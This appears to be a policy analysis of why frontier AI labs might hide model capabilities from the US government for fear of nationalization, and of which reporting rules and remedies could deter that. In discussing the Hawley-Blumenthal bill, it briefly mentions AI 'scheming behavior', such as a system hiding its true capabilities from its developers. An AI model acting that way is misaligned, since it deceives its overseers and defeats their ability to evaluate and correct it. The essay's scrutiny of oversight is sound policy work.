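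A lab that withholds a model for safety wants help from government agencies, because they know more than the lab does about foreign hackers and weapons. AI Frontiers suggests using the time before release as an "adaptation buffer", when security firms use the new model to fix flaws before attackers have it. Anthropic did this with Mythos.

A rival can copy a model by buying access to it and training its own model on the answers, which a lab can prevent by not selling access. A spy can also steal the weights. AI Frontiers points out that a country trying to overtake the American labs would have to steal internal models, because released ones are already months old. Labs are not well protected against such theft. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 met the second of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND, the fifth of which is meant to stop the world's most skilled attackers.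 A lab in this position has good reason to ask the intelligence agencies for help, though it might worry that telling more people about the model would lead to more leaks.

Competition becomes a stronger motive for secrecy as models get better at research, because a company gains little by selling its rivals a tool that would help them catch up. In 2025 Google was already giving its engineers a coding assistant trained on its private data, which it didn't sell. In the decision model, withholding a product costs a lab some income. If using the AI internally is worth as much as selling it, the lab loses nothing by withholding it, and may hide its progress even if it thinks a takeover is unlikely. Secrecy for competitive reasons could therefore also keep a government from learning of a lab's progress, even if nobody intends that.

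Legal risk is a good explanation for delay. Anthropic told investors that people could sue it for harm its models cause, and that the whole insurance industry might not have enough money to cover a catastrophe. A company that can't insure itself will want its lawyers to approve what it admits. This motive also makes a lab reluctant to report to the agencies, so silence towards officials doesn't prove that it fears a takeover. But legal risk should affect reports of harm more than reports of test scores, because nobody can sue a company just for having a capable model.

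None of the known cases looks like a lab hiding from its government. Anthropic discussed Mythos with officials before announcing it. OpenAI publicly warned about the danger of GPT-6.1 Astra while the model was still internal, and it boasted about its mathematics model. Safety is the most likely reason OpenAI kept Astra internal, although the public record doesn't show what officials knew about it before the press did. Computing cost may have played a part with Mythos, as some officials suspected, but Anthropic denied it.

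A lab that expected voters and Congress to push for a takeover would behave much like a lab worried about safety, telling officials but not the public. Unlike the lab worried about safety, though, it would have no reason to tell the public once the safeguards were ready. Anthropic and OpenAI did publish a good deal about Mythos and Astra, which counts against this explanation too. But nearly all of this evidence comes from two companies that talk about their models more than most, and it would not include a lab that had successfully hidden a breakthrough.

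### What leaders have said about nationalization

AI executives discuss nationalization openly. Altman has mused that AGI might be better as a government project, and in the session on X in early 2026 he acknowledged feeling the threat of nationalization "behind a lot of the questions", according to SoylentNews. He also called a close partnership between governments and AI companies "super important". Futurism reports that Casey Newton, a co-host of the podcast *Hard Fork*, thought Altman didn't want the government to nationalize the labs, at least for now, and hoped a Pentagon deal would relieve the pressure on the whole industry.

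If Altman did fear a takeover, he responded by offering the government a 5% stake in OpenAI. Townhall's *Sam Altman Is Looking to Hand Uncle Sam a Stake in OpenAI* (2026) also interprets the offer as a response to political pressure, though Townhall is a conservative site that dislikes state ownership and was guessing at his motives. Offering the government shares invites more scrutiny of what the company owns, which would be an odd choice if it were hiding something.

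The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has described the most explicit threat. In a December 2024 interview with the journalist Bari Weiss, he said that Biden administration officials had told him in meetings that spring not to fund AI startups, because two or three large companies would dominate the industry under close government control. By his account, when he objected that the mathematics behind AI was already public, they answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same again. Andreessen said the meetings helped persuade him to support Donald Trump.

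The administration's published policy was much milder. Its 2023 order required reports from the largest developers and left startups alone, and in July 2024 a Commerce Department agency advised against restricting models whose weights anyone can download. These policies are hard to reconcile with a plan to classify the underlying mathematics. Andreessen invests in startups and had criticized the administration's approach to technology, so he had reasons to remember the meetings unfavorably. But the government once did something similar under the Atomic Energy Act, and officials sometimes say more in private than they publish.

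Even if Andreessen's account is accurate, the plan would have given different companies different incentives. A small startup would have had good reason to hide a breakthrough. A leading lab might have wanted to show off its models to become one of the two or three chosen companies, which would have given up their independence in return for protection from competitors.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei accepts that reducing the risks of AI will take some government action, but warns that such action can "destroy economic value or coerce unwilling actors". He wants rules to be as simple as possible and to impose the smallest burden that works, though he thinks there is a decent chance that much stronger measures will eventually be needed. Much of the evidence for those measures would come from labs' own tests, so executives who share his worry about clumsy regulation could affect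 their timing by deciding what to publish, though Amodei's company, Anthropic, has published a lot so far.

Politicians have also become more open about government ownership. Dolan's *Automatic for the people?* recounts that in June 2026 Trump said he had been considering government investment in AI companies for more than a year. Vice President JD Vance said that month that the Republican Party's economics had moved from Milton Friedman to Alexander Hamilton, meaning from free markets towards a state that builds up industries. This interest was mainly about money, so a lab couldn't have avoided it by understating a model's hacking ability.

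### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's prospectus, which the company made public on 26 October 2026, is the most useful document on what a lab fears from the government. The press has picked out several warnings about the state:

- Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), based on an earlier copy, lists the February ban on federal use, the Pentagon's supply-chain designation and the June export controls. Anthropic warned that similar actions could happen again.
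- Anthropic also mentions the Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026), and says that keeping its limits on military use has cost it revenue.
- Officials could respond to the company's views by investigating it, enforcing rules selectively, passing it over for contracts or making visa decisions that affect its staff. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report, takes this list from Politico.

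Nolan noted that the filing also mentions possible nationalization, so Anthropic did not hide the subject from its investors or from officials who could read it.

Most of these warnings concern the company's opinions and contract terms. The exception is the June controls, which followed a report about what a model could do. If Anthropic's lawyers are right about the main danger, the company could lower its risk more by keeping its opinions to itself than by hiding its test scores. Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better* predicts a further threat from the Congress that takes office in January 2027, because voters of both parties oppose data centres and worry about their jobs. Hiding a model wouldn't address either complaint.

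Zvi thought Anthropic's prospectus played down the danger of AI, though reporters were struck by how alarming it was. He noted that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated the problem of controlling AI as fairly ordinary. He thinks the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. If he's right, Anthropic understated the danger to reassure investors, not because it feared a takeover.

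The prospectus may also have left out a cheaper way for the government to take control. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) gives the example of a company with 100 million shares worth $2 each. The government could seize them all for $200 million, or take 51% for $102 million and still control the company. It might need to take less of Anthropic, because two special shares carry most of the power. One lets a trust appoint a majority of the board, and the other gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Neither gives its holder any claim on the company's profits or assets.

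The Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay fair compensation for the two shares, but it's unclear how a court would value them. As an arbitrary example, if a court decided that control of Anthropic was worth 5% of the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was seeking, the government would pay $70 billion. Porcaro thinks ordinary shareholders might have a weak claim to compensation, since they bought into a public benefit corporation, whose directors may put its mission ahead of profit. He expects a seizure would lead to lawsuits and engineers leaving, and he doubts the government will try it soon. His argument may be compatible with Nolan's if the company warned of nationalization in general without discussing the seizure of these two shares.

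This possibility gives founders more reason to fear a takeover than the earlier discussion of compensation suggested. They would lose control and might receive little for it, while investors would keep shares in a company run by officials. Meta and OpenAI also separate control from ownership. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but has 61% of the votes, and the nonprofit that controls OpenAI owns 26% of it.

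Anthropic's accounts also weaken the argument that a lab can't afford to be secretive. On 30 June 2026 it had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Zvi. The forum post on secret intelligence explosions gives a guess of $10 billion to $100 billion for the cost of one, so Anthropic could have paid for it without telling new investors anything. But it also owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computing over the next decade, and to pay that it has to keep selling good models, whose quality its customers can judge.

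### What kind of record would show the motive

The clearest proof would be a message, memo or board minutes showing that a lab's leaders decided not to tell officials about a particular result because the government might take control. General remarks about nationalization would not be enough, since executives make them in public.

Evidence that a lab told different audiences different things would be almost as useful. If a company gave its board one set of test scores and gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a lower set for the same model, that would prove it had deceived the government. But it might have done so to win a contract or avoid delaying a launch. Investigators would need to know who asked for the lower scores and why.

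Timing could help separate the motives. If a lab had briefed officials regularly and stopped after the June order against Anthropic, while continuing to brief its investors and cloud suppliers, fear of the government would be a likely explanation. If it stopped briefing all of them at once, competition or legal advice would be more likely. Checking this would require knowing when staff first measured each important capability, when officials heard about it, and when the public did. Companies publish the last date but rarely the first two.

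Former employees could testify about a decision to hide capability from the government, and a lawsuit or congressional subpoena could force a company to hand over its messages. Even then, the most revealing discussions might stay private, because American law usually protects confidential legal advice between a company and its lawyers. Executives worried about a takeover would probably consult lawyers and write little down.

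## How could reporting rules keep labs from hiding progress?

A rule that requires labs to report their progress can give them another reason to hide it. If a lab's reports might lead officials to take control of it, the lab gains by reporting as little as the wording allows, for instance by testing a new model half-heartedly or interpreting a definition narrowly. Most American rules and proposals are meant to find out whether a model is dangerous. Few deal with labs' fear of what officials will do with the results, and one prominent bill would increase that fear.

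### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2025. It covers anyone who trains an AI system using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a scale that only a few developers had reached at the time. These developers would have to join the programme and give the energy secretary whatever it needed on request, including code, training data, model weights and training details. A developer that refused, or that released a system without complying, would pay at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

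The programme would also advise Congress, and if superintelligence seemed likely to arrive, its staff would have to propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The officials who received a lab's weights and its worst test results would also be drafting the options for taking it over. They would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year until the programme ended after seven years, so a lab would face the same risk with each new model. Senator Blackburn's draft bill repeats the phrase about nationalization word for word, which makes it harder for a lab's lawyers to dismiss it as one senator's rhetoric.

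A lab would have some room to hide a model under the bill. The bill bans a non-compliant developer from "deploying" a system, but defines deploying as giving access to someone outside the company. The duty to hand over information is broader, since the bill counts a company as a developer once it takes steps to start a training run. The secretary could therefore ask about an internal model, but would first have to know that it existed. The bill's list of incidents to study includes "scheming behavior", such as a system hiding its true capabilities from its developers, but the bill has no separate offence for developers who hide those capabilities from the government.

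*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, welcomes the prospect that under the bill, officials would learn essentially everything about an advanced system before the public could use it. It takes the bill's mention of nationalization as a sign that the senators are serious about superintelligence, but doesn't consider whether this would make labs less candid. Its main criticism is that the bill doesn't require disclosure before training begins or before a company uses a system internally.

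*Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that the bill would take up time and money that American developers need to stay ahead of foreign rivals. It quotes Dean Ball calling the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The bill doesn't quite create a veto, because a developer that had joined the programme and supplied all the requested material could release its system whatever the tests showed. But a secretary could delay a release by repeatedly asking for more material, so Ball's description might prove right in practice.

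The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has not become law. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again. Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will then control both chambers and their leaders want to pass AI legislation, but he expects little enthusiasm from the White House.

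### What labs have to report now

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 relies on companies' cooperation. Officials spent two months developing a framework from it, and presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House on 4 August. The companies agreed to the framework, but the administration does not plan to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes it from the accounts of people familiar with the process. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk, but apparently defines neither condition clearly. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using benchmarks that officials may classify. A developer can then hand over its model for up to 30 days before release, and faces no penalty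 if it doesn't.

Classified benchmarks make it harder for a lab to keep a model just below a threshold, because the lab doesn't know where the threshold is. They also make it harder to predict how officials will respond to a strong result, which is what a lab that fears nationalization most wants to know.

The framework may also penalize labs that cooperate. Nolan cites an Axios report that a company's own employees would have limited access to a model while officials reviewed it. A lab that used the model for research could lose its best tool for a month, which would give it a reason to submit the model late, or to keep it for internal use and never submit it. Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible, so they wouldn't see most internal models anyway.

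California's SB 53, which Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers internal models. Its strictest duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must normally send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger. The law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

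A lab has less to fear from California's emergency office than from the Pentagon, because the office can't take over a company. But the law lets the state pass these reports to the federal government. The company also assesses its own risks under a framework it wrote, so the state learns only about the risks the company chose to examine. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on the law's first year, argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

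New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The effect of such a deadline depends on what counts as an incident. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank that marked up a proposed federal framework in June, points out that Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks, and officials still haven't settled which incidents are "critical" enough to report. A company that isn't sure whether an event qualifies can delay reporting it while its lawyers decide.

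Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, but it has no legal force. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* described it that month as an agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, so the companies would mostly be reporting to people they had appointed themselves.

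| Rule | Who reports | What they report | To whom | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 (not law) | Developers above 10^26 operations | Code, data, weights and training details, on request | Energy secretary | At least $1 million a day |
| June 2026 order | Labs that volunteer a covered model | The model, up to 30 days before release | A group of federal officials | None |
| SB 53, California | Large developers | Summaries of internal-use risks; incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation |
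| RAISE Act, New York (from 2027) | Large developers | Incidents within 72 hours | State financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| White House accord | Six signatories | Evidence about their internal controls | Outside auditor and their own boards | None |

In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, Gizmodo reported that month in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*. The appointment has not yet created a binding duty to report. At the end of November, the Hungarian business site Portfolio, retelling an Axios summary, reported that there were still no new federal laws and no real enforcement. Having an intelligence chief in charge could encourage labs to share secrets they wouldn't give a civilian regulator, but it could also worry a lab that expects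 the security agencies to want its model.

Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants oversight to sit in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". Aviation already keeps some reports away from the people who might punish their authors. Since 1976, pilots have reported their own mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator has agreed not to use those reports against them, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. A similar agency for AI might hear more from labs than the NSA does. The separation would be hard to maintain, though, because an agency that learned of an extremely dangerous model would have to tell someone with the power to act.

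### Proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's chief executive asked for much stronger rules on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they trained a new frontier model or began to use one internally, and would publicly report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block their release, training or internal use.
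- Independent evaluators would work inside each lab with about as much access as its employees.
- A lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and a regulator could extend the wait.
- The government could stop a lab from training or using models above certain capability thresholds if its safety measures had not kept up.

Amodei prefers the last rule to a cap on the computing power labs use for research, because the rule would reward labs for improving safety. He argues that voluntary promises aren't enough, since one company that abandons them could endanger the public. In the meantime, Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. It also plans to try a 14-day wait before using new models for research.

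Of the proposals described here, this one would do the most to expose internal models, because its duties begin when a lab starts training. But it also gives labs a strong reason to understate their progress. At the pace of progress Anthropic has measured, a 90-day wait would set a lab back by about three-quarters of a doubling in the length of task its models can handle. A lab could avoid the wait by claiming that its new model was only a modest improvement, so someone other than the lab would need to decide whether a model was "much more capable".

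Critics doubt that anyone can measure this reliably yet. Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* quotes Pankit Desai, who runs the security company Sequretek, saying the government can't enforce thresholds until the measures exist. According to Portfolio, David Sacks objected that Anthropic's plan is regulatory capture, meaning that a company is shaping the rules to suit itself. He claims that a model bill circulated by Anthropic's lobbyists would apply at a hundredth of the computing power behind today's best models, and that the fixed costs of audits and embedded inspectors would hurt small companies far more than large ones. Amodei says his rules would apply only or mainly to frontier developers.

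Others think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who is working with Senator Bernie Sanders on a permanent ban on superintelligence. A ban would give a lab close to superintelligence an especially strong reason to hide its progress, since reporting it would end the project.

Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's essay. They propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and society could adjust those limits over time. They also propose requiring proof that safeguards are ready before a lab crosses the next capability threshold. They want a shared way to measure progress, and Portfolio reports that they suggest including perplexity, a measure of how well a model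 predicts text. The statement does not name a regulator, a law or a penalty.

A shared measure would help officials compare labs, which would make it harder for a lab to understate its progress. A weak model can't easily get a good perplexity score on text it has never seen, but a strong model can get a bad one if its developer submits an early version or deliberately handicaps it. An outsider would have to choose the model and run the test to catch a lab that wanted to look weaker than it was.

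### Changing the lab's calculation

In the earlier decision model's worked example, a lab worth 100 gains 0.5 by hiding when the chance of discovery is 10%. The table below changes one number at a time. The original numbers and the sizes of the changes are all arbitrary.

| Remedy | What it changes | Gain from hiding |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.5 |
| Embedded evaluators, whistleblower protection | Chance of discovery rises from 10% to 20% | −3 |
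| Larger fines | Penalty rises from 5 to 10 | 0 |
| Compensation | Share of value lost in a takeover falls from 60% to 40% | −2.5 |
| Published limits on intervention | Chance of a takeover after disclosure falls from 20% to 15% | −2.5 |
| Contracts | Reward for disclosure rises from 5 to 8 | −2.5 |

**Embedded evaluators** could raise the chance of discovery more than any paperwork, because they would see which models a lab's researchers use. Amodei's September plan would also let them publish their findings with limited redactions, and he compares them to the supervisors inside large banks. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNBC's, quotes a banking law expert, Julie Andersen Hill, who rejects the comparison. A bank supervisor can restrict a bank's growth, force out its managers or even close it, while the evaluators in Amodei's plan could only investigate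 and report. If the company chose them, controlled what they saw and could ignore their conclusions, Hill thinks they would be much like an internal compliance department.

Evaluators don't need the power to close a lab to expose a secret, so Hill's criticism matters less for concealment than for safety. Who the evaluators are and how much access they get matter more. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's June framework would rate evaluators and assign them to companies, so that a lab couldn't pick the most lenient one. Even a well-chosen evaluator might miss a small project that the lab's leaders kept off its main systems. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, says some risks may appear only under conditions that testers never try.

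Amodei would also allow evaluators to come directly from the government. They would be more independent of the company, but a lab that feared a takeover might see their arrival as the start of one and hide more from them.

**Whistleblower protection** makes a secret harder to keep, especially when many people know it. In the earlier example, hiding stopped being worthwhile once 25 people knew. If protection doubled each person's chance of revealing the secret to 1%, that number would fall to 13. A lab could respond by telling fewer people, but this is difficult when a breakthrough involves hundreds of researchers. California's protection covers employees whose work involves assessing or managing critical risks, so an engineer who hears about a hidden result from a colleague may not qualify. Protection also does little for someone who would have to reveal classified information, and labs do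 more classified work every year.

**Fines** matter only if the government discovers the secret, so a lab that sees a 10% chance of discovery discounts them by 90%. Existing and proposed fines are also tiny for companies of this size. S. 2938 would fine a lab at least $1 million a day, or about $180 million for six months of concealment. The penalty of 5 in the example corresponds to 5% of the lab's value, which would be about $48 billion for Anthropic at its May valuation. At $1 million a day, a lab would take more than 130 years to owe that much. For a lab ten times as valuable as the one in the example, the fine would have to exceed four-fifths of its value, and no court is likely to approve that for a missing report. Personal penalties could deter executives more, but prosecutors would have to prove that an executive knew the report was false, which is difficult if the lab didn't test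 its model thoroughly.

**Compensation** would reduce what a lab's owners lose. The Fifth Amendment rarely requires it for anything short of seizure, so Congress could offer to pay for lost sales if a review later found that an order like the one against Fable 5 was unjustified. Congress could also base payment for a seized model on the capabilities the lab had already reported, which would give the owners a reason to report everything. The main objection is that taxpayers would be insuring some of the world's richest companies against the consequences of building dangerous products. A lab might also exaggerate its capabilities to raise the payment, and founders who care mainly about control would still lose that control.

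**Published limits on intervention** would tell a lab in advance what officials could do with a report. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the government should be able to block dangerous models but shouldn't have overly broad power. In October, the company proposed a specific threshold in a confidential draft bill that Politico obtained. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that officials could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California uses the same numbers to define a catastrophic risk. Critics quoted in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) objected that technology companies were deciding how many deaths were acceptable.

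The company's view of the right limit changed quickly. Six weeks after that draft became public, Amodei wanted the government to be able to stop training above a capability threshold even if nobody had identified an immediate danger. If a lab's view can change this fast, Congress may struggle to write a limit that lasts for years.

A government can bind itself only partly. Congress can repeal any limit it sets, and a president can look for another law to use, much as Commerce applied an old export power to Fable 5 in a new way. But the steel seizure case shows that courts will sometimes stop a president during a war, especially when he has bypassed procedures set by Congress. A limit would therefore be stronger if the law set the procedure officials must follow in an AI emergency and ruled out others. It could require written reasons, a hearing within days and an order that expires unless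 a judge extends it, none of which Anthropic had in June.

Such a promise would be more believable for ordinary capabilities than for the ones a lab would most want to hide. An official who thought a model could let an enemy disable the power grid would act first and defend the decision in court later. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling on Anthropic suggests that judges might defer to the official.

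The limits should also not protect a lab that hid its model. If officials promised to be gentle with every lab, honest or not, they would make disclosing less risky, but they would also make getting caught less risky. Commerce's export control bureau already reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations. It could promise similar treatment to a lab that reported a dangerous capability before anyone else found it.

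**Contracts** and other favours reward disclosure directly, and the labs already want them. But officials may become reluctant to examine a company they depend on. Hill notes that after a crisis, critics often accuse bank supervisors of having got too close to the banks, even though supervisors don't usually buy anything from them. The Pentagon buys from the labs, and other agencies want early access to their models, so these agencies have more to lose than bank supervisors do if a model is found unsafe to use.

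Rewards also tend to go to companies that are already large. Only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the August framework, according to Nolan's source, and smaller labs fear that customers will come to prefer "government-approved" models. A small lab would gain little by reporting a breakthrough, so it would have more reason than OpenAI or Anthropic to hide one. The government could reduce this problem by giving every lab the same reward for the same report, such as a fixed amount of computing time or a guaranteed deadline for its review. But the Institute for Security and Technology warned that if a developer may release its model whenever the government's testers miss the deadline, the strength of the rule depends on their staffing.
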